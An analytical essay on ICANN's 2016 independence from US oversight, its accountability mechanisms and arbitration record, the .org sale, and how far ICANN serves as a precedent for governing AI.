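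In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, began to reveal how much of the world's communications the agency was collecting. The IANA contract had no part in the surveillance, since the root zone contains no private messages. Mueller still thinks linking the two politically was not entirely unfair, because both raised the question of how far others should trust the United States with the internet. That October, the leaders of ICANN and the other main technical organizations called for "accelerating the globalization of ICANN and IANA functions". Brazil agreed to host a conference on the subject, NETmundial, the following April.

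If Mueller has the order right, Snowden sped up a decision already under way. The engineers' statement may have mattered as much as the diplomatic embarrassment. The United States could dismiss Russian or Chinese complaints as a bid for control, but it could hardly say that about the organizations that ran the system. Civil society groups were milder. The Best Bits coalition acknowledged that the American role had not been "hands-on", but said it had caused concern for more than a decade.

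### The conditions of March 2014

On March 14, 2014, NTIA announced that it intended to hand over its role and asked ICANN to organize the drafting of a plan. The plan needed broad support in the internet community and had to satisfy four principles:

- strengthen the multistakeholder model;
- keep the DNS secure, stable and resilient;
- give those who rely on the IANA services what they need;
- keep the internet open.

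NTIA added that it would not accept a plan that replaced it with a government-led or intergovernmental body.

That refusal did more to shape the result than the four principles, which the drafters of almost any competent plan could claim to meet. It ruled out the International Telecommunication Union and any similar body before the drafting began. Not everyone noticed this, and Scoop's *UN Officials Applaud United States Intent to Transition Oversight* (2014) reports that UN officials welcomed the announcement as a step toward "multilateral Internet governance", which normally means governance by states.

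NTIA later added reform of ICANN as a second condition for giving up its supervision. The timing gave reformers their best opportunity since 1998, because ICANN wanted independence and for two years could get it only by accepting limits on its board.

### Two years of drafting

The drafters split the work between a group of 30 people from 13 communities, which coordinated plans for the IANA functions, and another group, which worked on making ICANN accountable. By NTIA's count, participants worked more than 26,000 hours, exchanged over 33,000 emails and held more than 600 meetings and calls. These figures are good evidence of effort, but weaker evidence that the participants were representative. As Mueller points out, participation takes time and money, and the people with enough of both are usually specialists or businesses with something to gain.

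The IANA functions cover network addresses, protocol codes and domain names. The organizations responsible for addresses and protocols had their plans ready by January 2015. They already set their own policies and dealt with ICANN as a supplier, so they could largely continue as before. The five regional address registries, for example, proposed a service contract with ICANN that set performance levels.

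Names were harder because ICANN both made the policy and carried it out, and NTIA, the only outside party, was leaving. Some participants wanted a new organization to take over NTIA's contract and supervise ICANN from outside. Others wanted to leave the work with ICANN and strengthen its internal controls. They compromised by moving the work into a new affiliate, now called Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), which performs the IANA functions under contract with ICANN. A committee of PTI's customers monitors its performance, and periodic reviews can lead to PTI's replacement.

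ICANN took over NTIA's role as the client, but the supplier, PTI, is ICANN's own subsidiary, so ICANN has little reason to be strict with it. The separation does make PTI easier to detach if ICANN fails, since the staff and the work are already in their own company. The National Science Foundation had the same kind of provision in 1993, when it kept the right to a copy of NSI's software and data. The separation of PTI will help only if someone is willing to use it.

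The drafters dropped NTIA's check on individual root zone changes without replacing it. They had concluded that it added little to security.

### The Empowered Community

ICANN has no shareholders or members who can vote out its board. The drafters created the Empowered Community to give outsiders some legal power over the directors. It is a California association of five bodies: ICANN's three supporting organizations, the At-Large committee and the governments' committee. It formally appoints every director except the chief executive, but it only confirms choices that other groups have made. If the board ignores a valid decision, the association can sue in a California court.

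A single body can start most challenges but needs support from others to succeed. Suppose At-Large objects to a budget. It has 21 days to accept a petition and another seven to find a second body that supports it. ICANN then holds a public forum, after which all five bodies have 21 days to take a position. If four support rejection and no more than one opposes it, the budget is rejected. A body that doesn't respond counts as abstaining, which doesn't help the challenger.

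| Power | Bodies that must agree | Use up to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a change to a "fundamental" bylaw | 3 | Several times since 2017 |
| Reject a change to an ordinary bylaw | 3 | One petition, which failed |
| Reject a budget or strategic plan | 4 | Never |
| Remove a director | 3, or the body that chose the director | Never |
| Recall the whole board | 4 | Never |
| Reject a board decision on a review of IANA | 4 | Never |
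| Start arbitration over a breach of the bylaws | 3 | Never |

The fundamental bylaws include those on ICANN's mission and on the Empowered Community itself. The board cannot change them without the community's consent, so it cannot abolish the body meant to restrain it the way it abolished user elections in 2002.

The Empowered Community gave its first approval in 2017, for a new board committee to handle complaints. Domain Incite's *Empowered Community makes first symbolic exercise of power* called it "largely symbolic". The most recent approval came on July 3, 2026, when four of the community's five bodies approved changes to the rules for overseeing the IANA functions, according to the Empowered Community Administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2026).

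The need for consent also seems to have influenced the board's decision not to propose a bylaw change that would have let ICANN enforce promises about website content. The change needed the approval of three of the five bodies, but Domain Incite's *GNSO mulls lawyering up over auction fund dispute* reported that only At-Large was in favor and that registries and registrars were firmly opposed. The board also had other reasons for dropping the idea.

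No challenge to the board has succeeded. Most opportunities pass without anyone trying, as in October 2023, when the period for contesting new rules on the nominating committee expired without a petition. At-Large has tried twice. In June 2025 it asked the other bodies to help it contest the board's decision to postpone ICANN's fourth accountability review, which was already overdue under the bylaws, but none did. A year later it petitioned to reject a bylaw amendment that, in its view, would make such delays official. The Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2026) records that this petition also ended without a second supporter, eight days after At-Large filed it.

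The other bodies had reasons. The country-code organization agreed that the reviews were in trouble but wanted ICANN to reconsider the whole system before starting another review. BTW Media's *The Empowered Community That Is Not a Member*, an analysis of both cases, argues that high thresholds protect ICANN from any single faction and also protect decisions the board has already made. It proposes keeping the final thresholds and adding a public hearing earlier, before a challenger has to find allies. This seems sensible, since neither of At-Large's complaints reached a joint discussion.

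Both disputes concerned reviews that the drafters had copied from the Affirmation of Commitments into ICANN's bylaws in 2016 so that the reviews would outlast American supervision. Less than ten years later, ICANN had postponed one past its deadline, and the body created to enforce the bylaws had allowed the delay.

### Congress and the courts

Opponents in Congress argued that the United States was giving up the only reliable check on ICANN and that authoritarian governments would take its place. In June 2015 the House voted 378 to 25 for a bill that would have required NTIA to certify that the plan met its conditions, then wait 30 legislative days. The Senate never passed it. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced a stricter bill in June 2016, under which NTIA could not have ended its supervision without a new act of Congress.

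Congress did use its control over spending, barring NTIA from using its funds to give up the role in fiscal years 2015 and 2016. The second ban ended with the fiscal year on September 30, 2016, the day the extended contract was due to expire. A House committee approved another ban for 2017, but Congress did not enact it in time.

Another old question was whether the root was government property, which only Congress can give away. GAO had called the matter unclear in 2000. In September 2016, according to Next TV's report on its opinion, GAO found that the root zone file was unlikely to be government property. However, the government's right to have ICANN continue the work was property, and NTIA would have disposed of it by terminating the contract early. NTIA avoided this problem by letting the contract expire.

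In the last days of September, the attorneys general of Arizona, Texas, Oklahoma and Nevada sued to stop the handover. They argued that it was an illegal transfer of government property and would leave their states subject to "ICANN's unchecked control", as UPI (2016) reported. Arizona's attorney general also predicted that it would harm free speech and give hostile governments new opportunities.

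On September 30, 2016, Judge George Hanks Jr. of the federal court in Galveston, Texas, refused to block the handover. *Judge says IANA transition suit unlikely to succeed* (Murphy, 2016) quotes his finding that the states had shown neither a substantial likelihood of winning nor a substantial threat of irreparable injury. The contract expired that night, and ICANN became independent of NTIA on October 1. *IANA Transition* (Domain Mondo, 2016) reports that the states dropped the suit two weeks later, so no court decided the property question after a full hearing.

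### What the United States still holds

ICANN is still a California corporation, and American courts can give it orders. In August 2016, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to let victims of terrorism seize Iran's domain, .ir, to collect on judgments against the Iranian government, partly because the seizure would have harmed others who depended on the domain. The outcome was good for Iran's internet users, but an American court decided it. California's attorney general supervises nonprofits based in the state and used that position in 2020 to oppose the attempted sale of the .org registry.

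ICANN is also subject to US sanctions law. It needs a license from the Treasury Department to do business with people or organizations under American sanctions, and it has had to apply for such licenses. A change in US sanctions policy could therefore cut off some of its customers without any change to ICANN's own rules. The Commerce Department also still has its agreement with Verisign on .com prices.

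A foreign government might reasonably say that the United States gave up the power it had never used and kept several legal powers that it does use. But those legal powers are less convenient for controlling the root. A prosecutor or sanctions official needs a legal basis for each case and may have to defend it before a judge, whereas NTIA could simply have withheld its approval.

### The predictions and the record

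The prediction that hostile governments would take over has failed so far. No government or group of governments has gained control of the root, and ICANN has not removed a country's domain or a website at the request of a censor. Critics had a point about the governments' committee. The Daily Signal's *Government Blesses ICANN Transition* called NTIA's assurance that governments could not gain undue influence "at best a half truth", because the board would need a larger majority to reject the committee's advice. But that requirement does not apply to any advice the United States objects to.

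The handover probably made ICANN's neutrality easier to defend. If NTIA had still been approving root zone changes in 2022, Ukraine could have taken its request about .ru to the US government, which was imposing sanctions on Russia at the time. Whatever the administration did would have been an act of American foreign policy.

The states' warning about "unchecked control" has proved more accurate. Courts can still check ICANN, but no outside body now has a contract with it to renew, and the Empowered Community has never overruled the board. Even Mueller, who favored independence and considers it a success, lists accountability among the remaining problems, according to Georgia Tech.

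Supporters also predicted that the United States would be in a stronger position to resist intergovernmental control of the internet once it gave up its supervision. The UN's twenty-year review of the World Summit was a chance to test this. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/173, which reaffirmed the multistakeholder definition from Tunis and made the Internet Governance Forum a permanent UN body. In CircleID's *Internet, Artificial Intelligence and the UN*, Wolfgang Kleinwächter, who helped draft the original definition and later sat on ICANN's board, calls the consensus fragile and notes that more than a dozen states expressed dissatisfaction with the text.

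The review fits the supporters' prediction, because most governments did not use this formal opportunity to demand control. But it is modest evidence, because the definition had also survived while the United States held the contract, and Mueller doubts that UN debates have ever had much effect on how the internet runs.

### Good design, or no test?

The drafters listed 37 possible crises, including insolvency, a rebellious board and capture by one group, and asked whether the new powers would deal with each. The exercise was useful, but none of the major crises has happened since, so the powers remain untested against them.

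Ten years without a crisis are therefore little evidence of how well the new backstop works. The sixteen years of the IANA contract were just as quiet, and NTIA refused no change during them, so the absence of a crisis can't show which arrangement was better at preventing one.

The 2016 design has two kinds of protection, which should be judged separately. One kind works without anyone having to act. To turn ICANN into a tool of governments, its opponents would have to win over the board, get around the ban on regulating content and obtain the consent of at least three of the five bodies. Nobody has openly attempted this, and the number of consents required may be one reason. These protections seem well designed, and the failure of the plan for content promises is some evidence that they work.

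The powers to reject, remove and recall depend on several organizations with different interests agreeing, within weeks, that a problem is serious and how to remedy it. The organizations might agree if the board did something outrageous. They have had two chances to act on a slower kind of failure, in which ICANN kept postponing a duty, and they took neither.

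## Can people harmed by ICANN's decisions get them reversed?

The Empowered Community can act only when several organizations agree, so it is little help to a single company whose application for a domain ICANN has rejected. ICANN's bylaws give such a company three remedies it can start alone: a request to the board to reconsider, a complaint to an ombudsman, and arbitration under the Independent Review Process (IRP). It can also try going to court.

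### Asking ICANN to look again

Anyone materially affected by an ICANN action can file a request for reconsideration. As ICANN (2023) explains in an arbitration filing, a committee of the board reviews the request and advises the full board. Filing is free, but the people who judge the request either made the decision or oversee the staff who did.

Three companies that had applied for .hotel sued ICANN in 2020 and called this reconsideration procedure a "sham". *ICANN names its Supreme Court judges* (Murphy, 2024) describes it as notorious for letting the board repeat its original position on the advice of the same staff lawyers. The .hotel companies had an obvious interest in criticizing the procedure, but arbitrators have also faulted the board's answers. ICANNWiki, an online encyclopedia about ICANN, records two such rulings. One panel found that the board had failed to apply the proper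 standards when it reconsidered decisions on .inc, .llc and .llp. Another, in a dispute over .sport, found that ICANN had ignored evidence that an expert was biased.

A request for reconsideration can have an effect even if ICANN's board never rules on it. In July 2026 ICANN confirmed that Verisign could cancel about 22,000 existing names of the form firstname.lastname.name. Patrik Fältström, a former chairman of ICANN's security committee who had held one since 2001, asked ICANN to reconsider, according to Domain Brief's *Was eine Registrierung wert ist, wenn die Registry aufhört*, a German newsletter report. He warned that whoever registered the shorter name, lastname.name, could then receive the previous holder's email. Others also filed requests, and ICANN combined six of them in October. On November 5, Verisign agreed to keep serving existing names as long as at least one registrar offered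 them, and ICANN voided its approval of the cancellations, according to Domain Brief's *Verisign will bestehende .name-Registrierungen auf der dritten Ebene doch weiter betreuen*. The requests probably helped, although supporters had also sent many letters.

The ombudsman examines complaints that ICANN or one of its groups has acted unfairly, and can recommend a remedy but cannot order one. The .hotel companies complained that the ombudsman had stepped aside from reconsideration requests about new top-level domains, where many of the most valuable disputes arise. In June 2026, staff asked the board to approve a clearer framework for the ombudsman's office, according to a board paper (ICANN, 2026).

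### Taking ICANN to arbitration

In an IRP case, a panel of three arbitrators decides whether ICANN broke its articles of incorporation or bylaws, not whether it chose the best applicant. But the bylaws promise fair, open and consistent treatment, so a good lawyer can present most complaints as a breach of one of those promises.

Filing a case costs a few thousand dollars, but each side normally pays its own lawyers. The arbitrators' fees and expenses came to $841,895 in a case that the registrar Namecheap brought over domain prices. Sophia Bekele, whose organization brought the .africa case, writes in CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* that a case costs millions of dollars in legal fees.

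ICANNWiki lists ten cases in which panels ruled between 2016 and 2022. The cases lasted from eleven months to almost four years, and claimants won at least part of eight of them. Few companies would spend this much on a weak case, so ICANN's poor record in these cases doesn't mean that it breaks its bylaws in most of its decisions.

The reforms of October 2016 strengthened the process through new bylaws that made rulings final and binding and let winners ask a court to enforce them. ICANN had treated earlier rulings as advice to its board. The reforms let claimants challenge the conduct of staff as well as the board. Claimants previously had to file within 30 days after ICANN posted the minutes of the board meeting in question. They now have 120 days from when they learn of the harm, as ICANN (2020) told one panel.

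The panel's powers remained narrow, however. It can declare that ICANN broke its bylaws and recommend that ICANN take no further steps until the board has considered the ruling. The bylaws do not let the panel award anyone a domain.

Since 2013 the bylaws have also called for a standing panel, a trained group from which the parties would choose their arbitrators. The panel was meant to speed up cases and make rulings more consistent. ICANN took until January 2024 to approve the members and until September to name them. The .hotel companies claimed that the delay had saved ICANN $2.7 million in fees while claimants had to cover some of the costs.

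The standing panel now exists. The ICDR, the arbitration center that administers the cases, publishes the panelists' biographies and expects parties to choose from these panelists. Murphy reports that one of the twelve is African and the rest are North American or European. He also notes that Jones Day, the law firm that defends ICANN in these cases, was to write the legal language of the revised rules.

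### What four winners received

ICM Registry applied to run .xxx, a pornography domain that the Commerce Department had asked ICANN to delay. ICANN's board rejected the application in March 2007, and ICM filed the first Independent Review Process (IRP) case to reach a ruling. In February 2010 the panel found that ICM had met the criteria and that ICANN had not decided fairly and objectively. ICANN had to pay the costs of the arbitration, including $241,372 that ICM had already spent. The ruling was only advisory, but the board approved .xxx in 2011.

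Bekele's organization, DotConnectAfrica, did worse in its bid for .africa, where it competed against a South African registry backed by the African Union. ICANN's board rejected DotConnectAfrica's application after the governments' committee objected, and in July 2015 a panel found that the board had broken ICANN's bylaws. A later panel took this ruling to mean that the board "must give reasons for its actions", according to Domaining Africa's *Amazon IRP Panel Notes the Precedential status of DCA Trust .Africa*. ICANN then let the application continue, but it failed the next stage because it lacked the required support from African governments, and the rival registry got .africa.

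DotConnectAfrica sued and lost without a trial of its main claims. It had told the arbitrators that it could not take its case anywhere else, because every applicant for a new domain had to promise not to sue ICANN. A California court held it to that argument, under a rule against taking opposite positions in two proceedings. Bekele says the court never heard her evidence of misconduct by ICANN's staff. The rule has a sensible purpose, but here it let ICANN benefit from a promise that ICANN had required.

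Amazon applied for the .amazon domain, and Brazil and Peru objected because they share the Amazon river and its region. ICANN's committee of governments advised against the application, and ICANN's board rejected it. In July 2017 a panel found that the board had followed that advice without exercising its own judgment or explaining its decision. It also found that the committee should have let Amazon submit a written statement. The board reopened the matter, spent almost two years seeking a settlement between Amazon and the governments, and then approved the application without one. Amazon got the domain in 2020.

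The .web case took longest. Seven companies applied for the domain, and Nu Dot Co won it at an ICANN auction in July 2016 for $135 million. Verisign had secretly supplied the money in exchange for Nu Dot Co's promise to transfer the domain to it. The runner-up, Afilias, argued that the deal broke the rules and that ICANN should disqualify Nu Dot Co. The losers also had a financial grievance because they had wanted a private auction, in which the winner's payment would have gone to them. Domain Name Wire (2026) reports that one applicant had promised Nu Dot Co at least $17 million if it lost.

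Donuts, another applicant, sued first, but a court dismissed the case because of the promise not to sue, according to Domain Name Wire (2021). Afilias began an IRP in 2018. According to ICANN's board resolution, *Consideration of Final Declaration in the Afilias Domains No. 3 Limited* (2022), the panel found in May 2021 that ICANN had broken its bylaws by moving toward a contract with Nu Dot Co before deciding whether the Verisign deal was allowed. But the panel refused to disqualify Nu Dot Co or give .web to Afilias, holding that ICANN had the expertise to judge the deal and should do so first.

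ICANN paid Afilias $450,000 toward its legal fees and $479,458 for its share of the arbitration costs. Afilias then asked the panel to interpret and correct its ruling. The panel called this request "frivolous" and awarded ICANN $236,884. The board then took 16 months to decide on the Verisign deal, according to Domain Incite, and ruled in Nu Dot Co's favor. Afilias, by then renamed Altanovo, filed a second IRP in response but withdrew it in July 2026.

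Verisign (2026) announced on July 22 that it was now the registry for .web, following a settlement whose details are confidential. Unlike .com, .web has no price cap. Murphy (2026), in *web could be a huge payday for Verisign*, infers that Verisign paid Altanovo to drop its case. If he is right, Altanovo, which had won the arbitration, was eventually paid by its rival rather than by ICANN.

### Winning without a remedy

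Bekele argues from cases like these that the IRP fails "to provide a meaningful remedy even when claimants prevail". She restated the argument for applicants in the current round in CircleID's *ICANN Accountability Without gTLD Remedies Is Just Documentation*. She is hardly neutral, since she won her case and was disappointed with the outcome, but her claim is easy to check. There are ten winners in total, counting .xxx, .africa and the eight later ones.

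| Domain | Ruling | What the winner wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| .xxx | 2010 | The domain | Received it |
| .africa | 2015 | The domain | A rival received it |
| .inc, .llc, .llp | 2016 | Priority over rivals | Still denied, according to Bekele |
| .charity | 2016 | A new review of its application | Received the review, and later the domain |
| .persiangulf | 2016 | To block the domain | ICANN never added it |
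| .sport | 2017 | A new decision against a rival | The rival received the domain |
| .amazon | 2017 | The domain | Received it |
| .islam, .halal | 2017 | The domains | ICANN rejected both in 2018 |
| .web | 2021 | The domain | Verisign received it |
| .org, .info | 2022 | The return of price caps | The caps stayed off |

Four of the ten got what they wanted, so winning sometimes leads to a remedy. Bekele's examples of wins without a remedy include .amazon, even though Amazon got its domain. She also says the .persiangulf case ended in January 2026, when the panel discovered that the claimant, a company in Bahrain, had been defunct since 2018. According to ICANNWiki, the claimant in that case was the Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of Arab states, and it won in 2016. Bekele may be describing the dispute over .gcc, which a company called GCCIX brought in 2021.

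Even so, she is right about most of the winners, since six of the ten did not get the result they had gone to arbitration for. Making the rulings binding did not obviously help. The .xxx and .amazon applicants succeeded under the old advisory rules, while the winners in the .web and Namecheap cases, which began under the new rules, did not. Two cases are too few to blame the new rules, but they show that a binding ruling does little for the winner when it binds ICANN only to a finding about its past conduct.

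Competition for the domain seems to have mattered more. Nobody was competing with ICM for .xxx or with Amazon for .amazon, so the board could grant the application without taking a domain from another company. The winners in the .africa, .sport and .web cases all had rivals. The winner in the .charity case also had a rival, so that case is an exception.

ICANN has a reasonable defense, because a panel that finds a flawed process hasn't found that the claimant deserved to win. Courts that overturn a government agency's decision also usually send it back to the agency. Awarding .web to Afilias would have deprived Nu Dot Co and Verisign of the domain before anyone had decided whether they had broken a rule. According to Domain Name Wire (2021), the panel accepted that it might be fair to describe ICANN as "caught in the middle" of a dispute between powerful companies. Disputes that get this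 far are also rare. ICANN (2023) told the second .web panel that the 2012 round had added more than 1,200 domains, while Murphy counts just over 20 IRP cases of any kind in 16 years. High costs are probably part of the reason there are so few.

The defense is weaker on what happens after a ruling. A court can cancel an agency's decision and hear the case again if the agency repeats its mistake. But an applicant who wins an IRP has to wait for the same board to reconsider, with no firm deadline, and may then have to pay for another IRP. In Namecheap's case, a panel found ICANN's removal of the price caps invalid, as CircleID's *Removal of Price Caps for .ORG and .INFO Found Improper by IRP* (2023) reported. By then the registries held contracts without caps, and ICANN could not restore the caps on its own. Namecheap (2024) filed a second request for an IRP almost two years later.

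In *The Public Interest and the Root*, published on CircleID, law professor Joanna Kulesza proposes an independent tribunal with power to order remedies. John Curran, the head of North America's address registry, replied that the Empowered Community already has binding power over ICANN. Karl Auerbach, whom internet users elected to ICANN's board in 2000, doubts that an outside body can do much to overturn a board's decision under California law.

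### The sale of .org

In June 2019, ICANN removed caps that had limited increases in the .org registry's fee to 10% a year. Namecheap, which wanted the caps back, asked the board to reconsider. So did the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The board refused both requests.

That November, the Internet Society announced that it would sell the Public Interest Registry, the nonprofit that ran .org, to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm. The price was $1.135 billion. Many .org names belong to charities, which had just lost their protection against steep price increases. A charity that has used the same web address for twenty years can't easily give it up, so a buyer with debts to repay would have had good reason to charge more. Fadi Chehadé, a former chief executive of ICANN, was advising Ethos, which increased suspicion of the sale.

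Hundreds of nonprofit organizations opposed the sale, and in January 2020 some of their supporters protested outside ICANN's offices in Los Angeles. Ethos offered to limit price increases to an average of 10% a year for several years and to set up a council to protect users. The Internet Society argued that the sale would give it a large endowment and make it less dependent on income from domain names. That was a serious benefit for the seller, but not for the people who held .org names.

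The registry's contract required ICANN's consent for a change of control such as this sale. California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, who supervises nonprofit corporations in the state, asked ICANN for documents in January. On April 15 he wrote to ICANN urging it to reject the sale, arguing that it would put profit ahead of the nonprofits that relied on .org. He warned that his office would take whatever action was needed to protect them. On April 30 the board refused consent. It objected to replacing a nonprofit with a company that had to serve its investors, and to the $360 million of debt the registry would have taken on.

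None of ICANN's three remedies stopped the sale. The board had already rejected the reconsideration requests about prices, and Namecheap's IRP, filed in February, did not produce a ruling until December 2022. The consent clause let the board refuse the sale, and the protest and the attorney general gave it reasons to do so. We can't tell how much each mattered. The board had extended its deadline several times before Becerra's letter, and it might have refused anyway.

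Still, Becerra was the only outsider in the dispute who could both demand an answer from ICANN and take it to court as its supervisor. That made ICANN fully accountable to him, but few people can count on an attorney general's help, because an attorney general chooses which cases to take up and answers to California voters. Becerra was also helping to stop a sale before it happened, which is much easier than taking a domain back from a company that already runs it.

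### Who could remove a root server operator?

A new dispute over remedies concerns the twelve organizations that run the root servers. In 2005 the National Research Council found that nobody was responsible for removing an operator that failed. A working group of operators and other members of ICANN's community spent six years on a plan to change that. Its chairman, Verd (2026), reported in *Root Server System Governance Working Group (GWG) Deliverables* that the group had approved the plan by consensus on February 18.

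The plan would create a council with 24 votes. The twelve operators would have one vote each, registries for generic domains such as .com would share six, and registries for country domains would share the other six. The operators would therefore hold half the votes on a council that was meant to oversee them and would have a role in appointing and removing them. If removal took a simple majority, the operators could block it by voting together.

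On October 15, 2026 the Internet Architecture Board, the engineers' committee that had defended the single root in 2000, sent ICANN's board its objections. Domain Brief's *Das IAB stellt sich gegen das geplante Aufsichtsmodell für die Root-Server* summarizes them. The committee thinks the plan would give operators secure funding and a practically guaranteed future without making them accountable. It asks for six changes before anyone sets up the council:

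- seats for users, governments, engineers and the regional address registries;
- equal voting weight for operators, domain registries and the other groups;
- no double votes for an organization such as Verisign, which runs two root servers as well as .com;
- an independent body to hear appeals over the appointment, suspension or removal of an operator;
- outside control of the council like the community's control over ICANN's board;
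- a binding agreement on funding before the council begins.

The plan's supporters can reply that it would be better than having no procedure, and that any system needs the operators' agreement because nobody can force them to join. The operators' long record of reliable service also counts in their favor. But a procedure that needs their support is least likely to work when several of them share the same failing.

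Others fear that the council would have too much power. The CircleID opinion article *ICANN's Ultimate Demise?* objects that the council could take root servers away from the US government, which runs several. Both criticisms could be right. The operators could protect one another when they agreed, while an operator in dispute with the others could lose its role with no independent body to appeal to.

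ICANN's board planned to discuss the proposal at a workshop in October. By early December it had not announced a decision.

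## How far does the comparison between domain names and AI hold?

Several people have proposed ICANN as a precedent for governing AI, although it has no way to remove a failing root server operator and six of the ten claimants who beat it in arbitration did not get the result they wanted. Others treat its record as a warning, or think domain names and AI have too little in common for either lesson to apply.

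### The published positions

In a Washington Post op-ed in July 2024, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman called for a "U.S.-led global coalition" on AI and named two potential models for global governance, according to Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*. They were the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, and ICANN. He wrote that the US government had established ICANN "to standardize how we navigate the digital world". Strictly speaking, private parties formed it at the government's invitation. ICANN is an awkward precedent for American leadership, because other governments objected to the US role in it for more than a decade and the United States eventually gave that role up.

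Milton Mueller takes the same history as an argument for limiting the role of states. His 2025 book concludes, according to Georgia Tech, that people outside government can run critical infrastructure and largely protect it from geopolitical conflict. He expects states to use AI as a weapon or for surveillance, so he would rather explore multistakeholder bodies, industry self-regulation or new transnational arrangements. In his interview with Hendrix, however, he seemed to doubt that purely private institutions could impose hard rules, and he said he did not know where a better balance would come from.

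*From Firms to Computation* (2025) presents ICANN as a success that AI governance could learn from. It credits ICANN with several principles that the political economist Elinor Ostrom identified in well-run shared resources, including sanctions that increase in steps, up to the removal of directors. ICANN's community has the formal power to remove directors but has never used it.

Charles Mok, a researcher at Stanford who also serves on ICANN's nominating committee, rejected ICANN as a model in March 2026. He was responding to Chris McElroy's CircleID article *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, which noted that internet governance grew out of technical coordination while AI governance was starting with political summits. Mok's reply, *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, also in CircleID, argues that conditions in the 1990s were unusually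 favorable. The network was becoming commercial, the US government wanted to hand over its role, and respected engineers were ready to take it on. Mok would keep ICANN's broad participation, which Komaitis (2023) had also urged in *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance*. Mok says that ICANN included civil society from the beginning and that AI governance has not. He is right about ICANN's beginning, but its users lost their elected directors within two years of getting them.

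Sophia Bekele, whose organization lost .africa after winning its arbitration, replied on CircleID that the multistakeholder model can hide capture and that the arbitration record proves it. She wants a new institution for AI that can examine staff conduct, hear all the evidence and give poorer countries a share in writing the rules. She thought Mok was recommending ICANN, partly because of a 2024 LinkedIn post of his. The passage she quotes from the post matches Altman's op-ed, and Mok says he never held that view.

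Bekele's cases are better evidence of weak remedies than of capture. To show capture, we would need to find a group that kept benefiting, but the rivals of the applicants that won their cases had little in common. African governments supported the registry that got .africa, for example, while .web went to Verisign.

Wolfgang Kleinwächter compares how the United Nations has handled internet governance and AI. The World Summit on the Information Society set up a working group of 40 people, including him, to define "internet governance". The UN's scientific panel on AI, which also has 40 members, first met in person in April 2026. Kleinwächter writes on CircleID that "AI governance" still has no agreed meaning, and he proposes working toward one. He would keep the multistakeholder approach of the internet governance definition. But he thinks AI needs rules "much more than Internet Governance"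 does, because the risks are higher and because AI systems can act on their own. By contrast, an institution was always in charge of each domain name registry and registrar.

Much of this disagreement is about which part of ICANN to copy. Mok would copy its model of participation, while Mueller would copy its independence from states. Altman seems to have admired how soon ICANN appeared after the Web began. None of them shows that an AI institution would manage anything comparable to the domain name system's root.

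### Who needs a common system?

The DNS needs one root because two holders of the same name would send people to different places, whereas two AI models can answer the same question differently without breaking anything. Mok asks whether any sane person wants "one world, one AI", and notes that most governments welcome a national AI industry but worry about a national internet. Unique names also gave ICANN an income, since registries and registrars can charge for each name and pass on a share, but an AI body would need another source of funding.

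William Drake, a veteran of the UN's internet debates, made the same point more generally at a June 2025 meeting recorded in Digital Watch's *WS #187 Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice* (2025). Countries agreed on radio rules because their signals would otherwise interfere, and on telephone rules because calls had to cross borders. He could not see which parts of AI "absolutely require" such coordination, and he warned against assuming that a serious problem creates a demand for international rules.

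The comparison with domain names is closest in one small part of AI, the standards that let agents from different developers work together. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as making a purchase.) Agents that deal with one another need a shared way to exchange instructions, and probably to identify themselves. At the same meeting, Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's core protocols, described new standards of this kind.

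The incentives differ as well. Suppose two developers have similar models ready, and a thorough safety test would take three months. Each might prefer that both run the test rather than neither. But a developer that skips the test can win customers if its rival tests, and avoids losing them if its rival doesn't. The two are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each has a reason to skip the test whatever the other does.

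Choosing a root is a coordination game, in which each player does best by doing what the others do. So no one has to enforce use of the official root, as New.net found when it tried to compete with it.

Like an AI oversight body, ICANN has to regulate companies that would sometimes do better by breaking its rules. Alejandro Pisanty told the Digital Watch session that domain companies agreed to sit down with engineers and civil society because they feared strong competition rules from the US government. His account fits the events of 1999, when NSI accepted ICANN's authority only in a settlement that the Commerce Department also signed. Pisanty asked why OpenAI, Google or Meta would agree to be constrained, and to help pay for it, without a similar threat.

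The state's role in the early internet weakens Mueller's reading of the history. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, points out that early internet companies worked inside a framework the state had built. ICANN then spent its first eighteen years under American supervision. Mueller can fairly answer that it has run without that supervision since 2016, but by then the registries had signed contracts and everyone was using the same root, so the hardest part of getting companies to join was over.

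Another participant, Andrew Campling, said he would start by comparing AI with social media rather than the internet. As in AI, a few dominant social media companies cooperate only when it benefits them, and he would begin with a legal duty of care. His comparison fits AI developers' incentives better than the comparison with ICANN does, but it offers few successes to copy.

### Judgment, secrecy and speed

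NTIA could answer most requests to change the root within a day because they raised questions with answers that staff could check. No comparable check shows how dangerous an AI model is. Vermeer's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), a study for the research organization RAND, found that scenarios of AI catastrophe lacked the detail and rigor of those for nuclear war. Mueller's *The Myth of AGI* argues that fears of human-level AI rest on three fallacies. Kleinwächter, by contrast, quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's comparison with a car that has no steering wheel. Mueller and Kleinwächter know ICANN's history equally well but disagree about whether AI poses a grave danger.

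Judging AI models is more like ICANN's decisions about .xxx, .africa and .amazon than its work on the root. In those cases, informed people disagreed about the merits, money was at stake, and governments pressed for an answer. ICANN handled them much worse than it handled the root. It could at least correct some mistakes, as when it approved .xxx four years after rejecting it. But an AI developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, cannot take them back once others have copied them.

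Weights also raise a secrecy problem that the root never had. The root zone is public, so in January 1998 anyone could confirm that Postel's copy matched NSI's. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model would give everyone the model, and a detailed report of its weaknesses could help attackers. Hadia Elminiawi, speaking at the UN meeting about African policy, suggested that developers publish their safeguards instead of their models. That would show outsiders which protections a developer had installed, but not how well they worked.

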